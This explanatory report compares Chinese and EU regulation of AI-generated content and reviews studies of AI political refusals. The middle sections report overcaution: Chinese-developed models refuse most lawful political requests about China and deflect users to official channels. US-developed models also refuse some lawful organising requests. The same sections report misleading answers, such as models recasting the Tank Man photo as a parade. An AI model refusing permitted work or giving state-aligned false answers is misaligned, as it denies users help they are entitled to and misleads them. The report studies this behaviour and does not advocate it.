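Article 9 of the Labelling Measures lets a provider supply files without visible labels if the user asks for them, as a film editor might. The provider must first set out the user's labelling duties and responsibility in the service agreement, and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The article makes no exception for the hidden label, which should therefore stay in the file.

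Investigators can then trace a harmful video back to the person who made it. The metadata contains the service's name and the item number, the service's logs can link that number to an account, and the identity check links the account to a person. This helps protect the people depicted, but it takes away the user's anonymity even when the generator refuses nothing. The same steps would identify someone who made a rude cartoon of an official.

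Tracing a file can still fail. To limit costs, as Yu also describes, the metadata keeps only the most recent platform that carried the file, not its whole route. Six months may be too short for a victim who finds a fake late. If someone strips out the metadata, tracing depends on whatever watermark or other protection the provider chose to add.

### The official figures

About four months after the rules took effect, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qianwen, Wenxin and other large services had added labels to more than 150 billion items and given users more than a billion files carrying AI labels, according to Yu's article. Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and other platforms had put notices on more than 220 million items. We can't tell from these totals how many items went without a notice, because most chatbot answers presumably never reach a social platform. The share of AI content on those platforms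 that carries no notice would matter most, but nobody has published it.

Yu also cites a survey taken one month after labelling began, in which 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% found them effective as a warning. The secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee ran the survey, and the committee issued part of the labelling guidance, so it was evaluating its own work. Yu gives no measurement to support the claim that labels have left less room for false information.

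Enforcement has continued since then. 羊城派 reported that by September 2026 the CAC's campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items of violating content. That total covers many kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how many items were deepfakes or lacked labels. Regulators had also taken a Sichuan company's chat and image service offline. That case is a clearer example of labeling enforcement, though the company had skipped its safety assessment as well as its labels.

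### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, which owns Douyin and Doubao, released the video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Users could give it photos, clips and sound as references for a new video. Pan Tianhong, who runs a popular Chinese technology channel, uploaded a photo of his face and got back a video with a voice very similar to his, although he had supplied no recording. Pan suspected the model had learned his voice from his channel's videos. ByteDance soon stopped accepting photos and videos of real people as references. People who wanted to appear in their own videos had to record their face and voice so that the app could verify them.

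Article 14 didn't require verification. A prompt telling the user to obtain consent would have met the duty for the face, but it would have done little about the voice, which the user hadn't asked for. Verification ensures that the person giving consent is the person on camera, which a checkbox can't do, but it also shuts out a user who has a friend's genuine permission.

ByteDance said publicly that it wanted to keep the creative environment healthy, which is closer to a reputational reason than a legal one. Legal duties may also have played a part, since companies rarely give all their reasons and Chinese providers of face and voice tools already have to complete assessments and satisfy a regulator. The Supreme People's Court's opinion can't have been the cause, because it came seven months later.

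Hollywood's complaints came after the restriction on real faces, so they are unlikely to have caused it. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large American studios, accused ByteDance of using copyrighted works on a massive scale. Disney and Paramount sent letters demanding that it stop. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' voices and likenesses while a generated fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt was circulating widely. ByteDance responded by promising to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses. This promise followed legal threats, so litigation is a more plausible motive for it than for the restriction on real faces.

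Some rules in Chinese courts would now favour the studios. China Youth Daily reports that the September opinion doesn't accept "the AI made it" as a defence to copyright infringement. Under the opinion, judges should match each party's liability to its control over the system and its duty of care. Once a studio has shown that the generator produced something substantially similar to its film, a developer that denies infringement must give evidence about its training data and how the model works. But the drafters left out the question of whether training on works without permission is itself unlawful, because they disagreed too much about it.

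### Rules for digital humans and AI companions

In April 2026 the CAC released draft measures on digital humans, which Tang (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, describes as virtual figures that simulate human appearance. The draft would forbid modelling a specific person from their likeness or voice without consent, according to the law professor Chen Bing (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*. It would also divide duties among technical suppliers, service providers, users and the platforms that carry the content.

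These measures are not in force. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *cybersecurity regulation in administrative measures for digital virtual human information services* (2026) lists the draft as being processed. In August, Chen was still urging the authorities to bring it into effect.

China's interim measures on human-like AI services are binding. Five government bodies published the measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026). They cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction, such as AI companions, and exclude customer service, work assistants and education tools that don't offer it. Providers must label AI content and make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, as Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports.

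Some of the prohibited content is familiar, such as incitement to subvert the state. Other bans concern how the service treats its user. A companion must not encourage or glamorise suicide or self-harm, verbally abuse the user, or coax out private information, according to Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026). It also must not flatter users excessively or make them emotionally dependent. A filter that checks one message at a time will often miss emotional dependence, because it builds up over many exchanges that look harmless.

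Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced shortly before the measures took effect that they were suspending their AI agent features, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The timing suggests a connection, but Xinhua doesn't report the companies' reasons. If the rules were the cause, the companies withdrew an entire function rather than train it to decline particular requests.

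### The classmate and the resignation video

A Chinese image service should block a request to undress a named classmate in a photo, because Article 6 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions bans content that the law prohibits and Article 10 requires checks on the request and the result. The classmate's consent wouldn't change this if the picture counts as obscene. Consent matters more for a clothed fake. In that case, the provider's specific duty before generation is to remind the user to get the classmate's consent, under Article 14. The classmate's best protection comes after the picture is made, through a notice, an injunction or a claim against whoever made it.

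The video of a head of government resigning conflicts with the ban on fake news, and here too labelling it doesn't make it legal. A satirist could argue that an obvious joke isn't news, but the provider would have to accept that argument before generating the video, and would risk its licence to operate by doing so. Someone who makes the same video with a downloaded model doesn't need a provider's agreement. If they post it in China without metadata or a declaration, the platform will add a notice only if it happens to detect the fake.

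## What Chinese-developed models refuse when tested

Chinese-developed language models refuse far more political requests about China than about other places, even when the requests are lawful and otherwise identical. The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested ten models. Four came from American companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two were small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Their study, like most research on the subject, concerns text, and the evidence on Chinese image and video generators is much more limited.

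### Changing only the place

Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen. Each asked for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity on one of 18 topics, such as the minimum wage or rules on online speech. Every request came in three versions that differed only in the two cities named and the word for the government. One version might name Beijing and Shanghai, another might name Washington and Atlanta, and the third used two invented towns. The version with invented towns helps show whether models react to place names in general. Each model received each request once, in a new conversation. The table gives the share of English requests that the models openly refused.

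| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| US-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain the 62-point gap in the first row. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, offered a practical plan when asked to help organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers made the same request for Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to officially approved channels.

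The US-developed models also treated China differently. Liu and colleagues' regression results imply that these models refused about two-thirds of requests to organise against the government in China and just under a quarter of requests to organise in its support. They refused almost nothing else. American companies don't need a Chinese regulator's approval to offer these models at home, so Chinese law is an unlikely reason. The developers may have worried about users who could be arrested, or the models may have learned from news reports that protest in China is dangerous, but the experiment didn't test either explanation.

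### Organising and opinion

Half of the 216 requests were for help organising other people through a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting. The other half were for help with something the user would do alone, such as researching and writing about the same policy. Within each half, some supported the government and others opposed it. The Chinese-developed models refused 59.7% of the requests to organise and 32.6% of the requests for help with individual tasks, averaged over the three kinds of place.

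| What the user wants to do | In support of the government | Against the government |
|---|---|---|
| Express an opinion | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
| Organise others | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

The Chinese-developed models were more willing to help someone criticise the government than to help someone organise a rally supporting it. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors left up a good deal of harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. When the activity was apolitical, such as a charity book drive, a request to organise it raised refusals by only 8 points, so a general tendency to refuse organising requests explains little of the difference.

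The models still refused far more criticism than that research would predict. They refused 42% of requests to express opposition, which involved no organising. To test whether the four Chinese-developed models could recognise the difference, Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of acting on them. Three did so, and they correctly labelled political criticism as not organising anyone 95.2% of the time, so their over-refusal doesn't come from an inability to distinguish criticism from organising. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify 62 of 432 items, all of them about political organising in China.

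### An inconclusive comparison with US models

Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese-developed models are especially strict about politics. They matched 58 harmful requests on political subjects, such as rigging elections or persecuting minorities, with 58 of similar severity on other subjects, such as hacking and harassment. The gap in refusals between Chinese and US models was 18.4 points wider for the political requests, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.243).

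With eight models there are only 70 ways to form two groups of four. The p-value is the share of those groupings, about 17 of the 70, that give a difference at least as large as the real one. For it to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, the real grouping would have to rank among the top three. The estimate also depends heavily on which American models are included. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, it drops to −0.9 points.

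This result is consistent with the experiment on lawful requests, because American companies have their own reasons to refuse to help someone rig an election. Chinese-developed models stand out more clearly when a citizen wants to do something legal in China. Even then, rewording a request often gets around the refusals, and the models that refuse most are not the hardest to get around.

### Political questions about China

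Pan and Xu found a much clearer gap between Chinese and foreign models when they asked about Chinese politics. They drew 145 questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and asked nine models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The models are from 2023 and early 2025, so these rates are dated.

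The models also refused harmless requests. DeepSeek, for example, declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. In other cases, the models gave false answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers left out or misstated everything essential, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models.

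DeepSeek's refusals are concentrated on a few subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) found this with a different method, asking models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. This is a useful test because the model doesn't need to know anything or take a position. On subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused 30.9% of pages, GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% and GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Over the whole collection, DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of the English pages, fewer than GPT-4.1's 3.9%. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as the reason, so the overall figures are not a good measure of political caution.

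### Deflection in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese-developed models still refused requests to organise more often than requests to express an opinion, by 29 percentage points compared with 27 in English. But the gap in open refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was only about 20 points in Chinese, down from 62 in English. Part of the drop is due to deflections, such as sending the user to official channels, which made up 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting deflections as unhelpful widens the gap again, but it remains smaller than in English.

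*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a Slovak think tank, found a different kind of deflection. It put the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories to four Chinese models. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to the Communist Party's leadership and China's commitment to peaceful development. On the ten most affected topics, Chinese official positions displaced much of the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin ones. The share rose from 41% in English to 83% in Mandarin for Kimi and from 8% to 62% for GLM-5, but was about 14% in both languages for Qwen.

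CEIAS found that the topic triggered these answers and that, apart from Taiwan, the country in question made little difference. Liu and colleagues found that the country made an enormous difference, but they were measuring different behaviour. They asked for help with political activity and counted refusals, whereas CEIAS asked for information and looked for official Chinese positions in the answers. A model could readily help with a petition in Toronto and still repeat Beijing's views when asked about human rights in Canada. The CEIAS figures are also less reliable, because its researcher asked each question only once in each language, had another AI model score the answers, and reached the models through an outside service that may add its own instructions.

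Asking in Chinese doesn't always make answers more restrictive. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided Beijing's terminology. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ten questions are too few to establish why. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, suspects that developers deliberately direct Beijing's position at English speakers. A simpler explanation may be that the Chinese questions used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but not in mainland China, so the model may have drawn on different training data.

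### From refusal to the official account

Refusals can fall while answers move closer to the Chinese government's position. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open-weight models that answer questions about images, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 pictures on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests, altered versions of some famous images, and questions that named a subject without showing it. They collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English.

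The models tested included four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. The study recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", its term for answers that advance the government's official account. An answer would count as state-aligned framing if it described the Tank Man photograph, in which a lone man blocks a column of tanks, as a military parade, or if it called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

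| Model | Release | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

This change matters because users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. Someone who doesn't know the Tank Man photograph has no reason to doubt a fluent description of a parade. Ordinary refusal tests also miss most such answers. Yang and colleagues found that searching for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but under 5% of the state-aligned answers.

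The rise in framing is large, but its cause is uncertain. Yang and colleagues call the trend descriptive because four generations are too few for a strong statistical test and the models also differ in size and design. Newer models may recognise more of the pictures, and a model must recognise an event to give the official account of it. Newer models' answers are also about four times as long, which leaves more room for an official phrase.

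The AI model that scored the answers probably undercounted the framing. In a sample of 200, it found fewer than half of the cases that a majority of three human experts identified, although the experts often disagreed with one another about what counted.

The nine models still refused 25% of the time when a question named a sensitive subject in words and showed no picture, and they gave a state-aligned answer 36.5% of the time. When they saw a picture of the same subject without its name, the figures were 1.4% and 9.8%. Tests with pictures alone could therefore understate how often a model refuses or gives a state-aligned answer about a subject it has clearly identified.

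### Refusals by American systems

US-developed models also change what they refuse, sometimes without any announcement. Dai and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test every two weeks in the summer of 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's didn't increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing the pages "Medical abortion" and "History of abortion", and GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose soon afterwards. To rule out chance, the researchers ran some pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time but never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers.

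At about the same time, Texas legislators passed a bill that would let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication. Dai and colleagues treat the link suggested by this timing as speculation. Repeating an encyclopedia article is not distributing medication, and OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion.

For images, the clearest measured difference between countries comes from DALL-E 3, made by the American company OpenAI. In January 2025, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues gave it prompts about everyday situations, translated into local languages with the country named (*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, 2026). It refused 72% of political prompts set in China, 66% in Taiwan, 52% in Ukraine (when written in Ukrainian) and 50% in Russia. The rate was below 17% for English-language prompts set in the United States, Britain, India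 and Australia.

Taiwan and Ukraine are high on the list, so DALL-E 3 wasn't simply avoiding pictures of authoritarian governments. It may have been avoiding places involved in international conflicts, or its filters may have handled some languages badly. The test can't distinguish these explanations because the language changed along with the place. When Urman and colleagues tested OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, they found no major skew, with refusals no higher than 20% in any category. Google's Imagen 4 refused none of the prompts.

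### Chinese image and video generators

Journalists have tested several Chinese generators with sensitive prompts but haven't measured refusal rates. The earliest reports, from 2022, covered prompts blocked by Baidu's image generator, ERNIE-ViLG. Kling, a video generator from the Beijing company Kuaishou, later blocked prompts based on their wording. It returned error messages for "Democracy in China", President Xi Jinping and the Tiananmen Square protests, according to Digital Watch's *China’s new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship*.

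Some services also check uploaded pictures. All Global News' *Chinese AI Video Startup Blocks Sensitive Images* reports that the technology site TechCrunch tested Sand AI, a service that turns a still picture into a video. Sand AI rejected pictures of Xi, Tank Man, the Taiwanese flag and symbols of Hong Kong's democracy movement. Renaming the files didn't get them past the filter, so it was evidently examining the pictures themselves. Hailuo AI, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, also rejected images of Xi.

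These checks show that filters existed and give examples of what they blocked, but they don't show how often the services refused lawful political requests or whether they would have accepted the same request about another country. No one appears to have tested Chinese image generators the way Liu and colleagues tested text generation, using matched prompts for, say, a protest poster in Beijing and one in Toronto.

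### Is regulation the cause?

Liu and colleagues consider three explanations for the broad political refusals they found: caution about the law, the content of the training data, and spillover from safety training on other harms. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Caution about the law fits the main pattern well, because a company worried about Chinese regulators has good reason to treat Beijing differently from Toronto and to be warier of a rally than a complaint. More direct evidence comes from DeepSeek's own service, where many of the refusals that Dai and colleagues recorded were error messages reading "Content Exists Risk". These messages point to the company's filters rather than a gap in the training data. Chinese rules require such screening, though the messages don't prove that DeepSeek added the filters because of the law.

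The timing of model releases offers some further support. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023 and refused 10% of their questions. The Chinese models released afterwards refused 32% to 60%. But ChatGLM had academic origins, which may have made its developers less restrictive, and Pan and Xu don't treat the comparison as proof.

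Chinese companies also behave quite differently from one another under the same national rules, as the CEIAS results for Qwen and Kimi show. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found a division between internationally and domestically focused Chinese models. The study measured how favourably the models described people, so it offers little direct evidence about refusals, but it suggests that a company's intended market matters as well as its home country.

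Training data probably explain some of the official framing. In the image tests by Yang and colleagues, the two non-Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 1.6% of the time in English and 6.4% in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, likewise reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. State media and censored websites in the Chinese-language training data could plausibly explain this difference in American models, whereas Chinese content rules are unlikely to.

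The training data are a weaker explanation for refusals to help organise. Kimi could explain how to run a petition, and did so for a Canadian city. It could still have learned from its data to answer differently about petitions in China. Pan and Xu found that switching from English to Chinese changed refusal rates much less than switching from a foreign model to a Chinese-developed one, which also suggests that Chinese-language data don't fully explain the refusals. For state-aligned framing, however, Yang and colleagues found that the language mattered about as much as the model's origin.

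The Chinese-developed models refused 28.5% of lawful requests set in invented towns and 86.1% when the place was in China. Spillover from other safety training could explain refusals that no Chinese regulator would be likely to demand, because a model trained to avoid violent unrest may react to words like "strike" and "protest" wherever they appear. But it can't explain why the rate was so much higher for places in China. Pan and Xu also found that the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions about China, which general over-caution wouldn't predict.

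Legal caution seems the best explanation for the extra refusals of political requests about China, though the other two explanations probably contribute. The shift from refusal to official framing is harder to explain. China's safety standard caps refusals, which gives companies a reason to use official framing instead. But the cap dates from the 2024 technical document, which came out before the first of the four Qwen models, so its introduction can't explain the later rise in framing.

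### The petition poster

The poster for a lawful petition against a city government in Beijing resembles the requests that Chinese-developed models refused most, because it concerns China, opposes the government and would help bring people together. Such a model would probably decline to write the text if asked in English. If asked in Chinese, it might give useful information about submitting a complaint through official channels instead of writing the poster.

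An American model might not help either, since American models often refused to assist opposition organising in China. That refusal rate also covers strikes and sit-ins, however, and a petition may seem less risky. The user's chances of getting the picture are harder to estimate. DALL-E 3 might well have refused, while its successor would be less likely to. Chinese image generators have blocked some political subjects, but the published checks don't show whether they would block an ordinary petition.

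## The EU's transparency duties: labelling instead of refusing

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when AI has made or altered certain content, but it doesn't require a generator to refuse anything. If a user asks for a realistic video of a head of government announcing a resignation, the generator's provider can make the video and comply with Article 50 by putting a machine-readable mark in the file. A Chinese provider would have good reason to refuse that request, because China bans fake news videos even when they carry a label. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk can lead to refusals, but they apply only to the most capable general-purpose models and concern dangers such as biological weapons.

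### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides the duties between providers, which put AI systems on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work.

| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | The AI is obvious |
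| 50(2) | Providers of generators | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | Standard editing and minor changes |
| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that infer emotions or sort people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to the system | None beyond criminal investigations |
| 50(4) | Deployers that make deepfakes, or publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | A lighter duty for evident art or satire, and none for text under human review and editorial responsibility |

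Each paragraph also exempts some uses in criminal investigations. Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and to reach people no later than their first contact with the system or content.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties in detail. The final version came out on 20 July 2026 and replaced an earlier draft, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

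The marking duty covers most of what a generator produces. Face swaps, imitations of a particular person's voice and AI-written summaries of articles need a mark, but spelling corrections, translations and blurred faces don't. The duty also applies to open-source generators. Under the European Commission's reading, however, it doesn't apply to a developer who publishes only a model, without a complete AI system around it, but to whoever builds a service from that model. Someone who runs the model on its own at home could therefore produce unmarked images.

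The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic images, audio and video of "existing" people, objects, places and events. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic portrait of an invented person can count, but an elephant driving a car doesn't. Content can count as a deepfake even if its maker didn't intend to deceive anyone. It may qualify if its likely audience includes children or older people who would be taken in.

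AI-written text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. A website that posts unchecked AI articles on EU policy must label them, but a newspaper doesn't have to if an editor has checked the facts and the publisher takes responsibility. A chatbot's news summary needs no label if only the user who asked for it can see it, though it may need a machine-readable mark.

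Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. The Commission had proposed February 2027, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *EU AI Act News* (2026). Deployers got no extra time to start labelling, but they don't have to label deepfakes made before August.

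### The resignation video

The European Commission gives an AI-generated video of someone who resembles a politician giving a speech as an example of a deepfake. If an advertising agency generates such a video, the generator's provider must put a hidden mark in the file, and the agency must add a label that viewers can see. The agency can't rely on the hidden mark, because viewers would need special software to read it.

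The duty to label doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission says this exemption covers individuals who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. If such a person posts the resignation video, the generator's mark should be in the file, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to show viewers a notice. The platform isn't a deployer just because it hosts the video. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings among the measures very large platforms can take against systemic risks, so such a platform may add a notice.

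The EU gives satirists more room than China, whose rules have no exception for satire. If the satire is evident to the audience, the EU still requires disclosure, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A clip of the prime minister resigning to become a circus clown would probably qualify for this lighter duty. A clip that looks like an ordinary news bulletin would probably need the full label, because its nature is unclear and the Commission applies the standard rules whenever content is both informative and creative.

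Labelling doesn't make unlawful content lawful. The video could still break national laws on defamation or on the use of a person's image, and its maker may need a legal basis for using the politician's personal data. A provider might refuse the request because of those laws or its own policy. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) describes Article 50 as a requirement for transparency about AI, and it addresses the harm of deception about where content came from, regardless of what the content shows.

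### Marks, detectors and labels in the code of practice

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, but it doesn't choose a technique. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which came out on 10 June 2026, does. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), the independent experts who wrote it, concluded that no single technique can currently meet all four requirements for most online content. They therefore ask providers to combine two:

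- Signed metadata records in the file whether AI generated or altered the content. A digital signature lets software detect tampering.
- An invisible watermark sits in the picture, sound or text itself, so it can survive when the metadata doesn't.

The code doesn't name C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, but the press-industry standards body IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that fits the code's description of the metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Providers may also keep logs or digital fingerprints of what they generate, but these aren't enough on their own.

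Under the EU code, marks should survive screen recording, cropping, compression and even printing and scanning, as far as feasible, while China's rules only encourage watermarks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers shouldn't process information about a work's creator in order to mark it, so the EU's marks should also reveal less about users than China's metadata, which can help investigators trace them.

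Bontcheva and colleagues also require a detection tool, because a mark is of little use to people who can't read it. The tool must be open to the public wherever the public may see the content. It is normally free to use, though a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of requests. The tool must delete a submitted file after checking it. For watermarks in plain text, providers can limit access to experts such as journalists and researchers, because the results are less reliable.

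Each tool may recognise only its own provider's marks, so someone who receives the resignation video without knowing which generator made it might have to try several. The code gives providers until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across companies, for example through a shared detector or a readable pointer in the file to the right one. Tools that look for other traces of AI when the marks are gone remain optional, because the drafters didn't consider them mature enough.

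Deployers can use a free EU icon as the visible label or design their own around the letters "AI". On a video, the label must appear at the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. Repeating the label helps viewers who join late or see only a clip, since they could miss the opening label that China requires. Audio without a screen normally needs a spoken disclaimer.

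The EU icon has three versions, for AI-generated content, AI-modified content, and cases where the viewer can open a second layer of information. Adding a word such as "modified" to the icon is optional, although *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, reports that versions with an added word were clearer and easier to notice in user tests in several EU countries.

The drafters relaxed several requirements. The first draft, from December 2025, would have made deployers classify content as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted, and would have required logging or fingerprinting where necessary. The second, from March 2026, would have required a publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video. In the final code, that watermark is one of several ways to meet the duty to make detection work across companies, though Freshfields considers that duty stricter than before.

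By 18 November 2026, the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney, ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Article 50 still applies to any of these companies that offer generators in the EU, but they must show compliance another way.

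On 8 and 9 July 2026, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Authorities will therefore mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and may count this in their favour when setting a fine. Reed Smith points out that signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that don't sign can expect more questions. The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the code's and explain the gaps.

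### The case for labels, and its limits

Labelling lets people make and share the resignation video while giving viewers a chance to learn that it is fake. It also gives officials less power over speech than a content ban does. An authority checking for a watermark doesn't have to decide whether the video is true, tasteful or good for the country, whereas China's safety standard requires someone to judge whether an answer harms "the national image". EU authorities still have to judge whether satire is evident or whether a fake could fool its audience, but a wrong decision would normally lead to a missing or unnecessary label, and the video could stay online.

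Labels can't address harms that don't depend on deception. A sexual deepfake humiliates the person shown even if every viewer knows it is fake. EU lawmakers evidently saw this problem, because they have since banned AI systems made to produce such images of identifiable people without their consent. Labels also do little against fraud. A scammer who clones a relative's voice has no reason to disclose it, and the person who answers the call is unlikely to have a detector ready.

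Honest users can accidentally remove the metadata that marks a file as AI-generated by copying, reformatting or re-uploading the file, as the legal news site Mondaq explains, so the code also calls for a watermark. But the watermark has to be robust only as far as the technology allows, and someone determined to deceive can look for a generator that doesn't add one. If most honest AI content carries a label, viewers may also trust unlabelled fakes more.

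Authentic footage is also at risk. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) notes that a politician caught on camera could claim that a real recording is AI-generated. Mistaken labels could support such claims. The paper cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warning labels in which 37.3% of the manually checked videos had a label although their information was benign, while 7.7% contained harmful or misleading information but had no label. Those labels warned about a subject rather than identifying AI content, so the error rates may not apply to AI labels, but they suggest that large-scale labelling produces many mistakes.

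Platforms seem to remove synthetic content far more than they label it, at least in what they report. The Digital Services Act requires them to explain their moderation decisions in a public database. Sekwenz examined the statements platforms filed under "Synthetic Media" between September 2023 and April 2026.

| Reported measure | Statements | Share of all 153.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Removing content | 129.8 million | 84.8% |
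| Showing content less prominently | 19.1 million | 12.5% |
| Labelling content | 1.4 million | 0.9% |

Platforms reported about 91 removals for every label. This doesn't show that they removed the content because AI had made it, since a synthetic video can also be spam or pornography. The database probably undercounts labels, because platforms use it to explain restrictions and may not regard an AI notice as a restriction. Meta's Facebook and Instagram filed almost 98% of the statements, so the figures mostly describe one company's reporting.

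The data also end before Article 50 took effect, so they can't show whether its labels work. But they do show that even a file complying with the AI Act may soon be taken down. A platform can remove a correctly labelled resignation video under its own rules, and for its maker, that may be much the same as a refusal by the generator.

### Refusals for systemic risks

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, give companies a more direct reason to refuse some requests. The Commission's indicative threshold for such models is 10^23 computing operations in training, according to Mayer Brown. The strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Article 51 of the Act, as adopted, presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold. Article 55 requires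 providers of these models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

A separate code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, names four risks that its signatories must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the AI
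- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions the same four and adds threats to fundamental rights.

If tests showed that a model could seriously help a novice produce a dangerous virus, the provider would have to reduce that risk. It could train the model to refuse the relevant questions, filter requests, remove certain papers from the training data, limit access to trusted users or delay the release. The choice depends on what the model can do, so a weaker model might answer a question that a stronger one from the same company has to refuse, whereas a content ban would treat both models alike.

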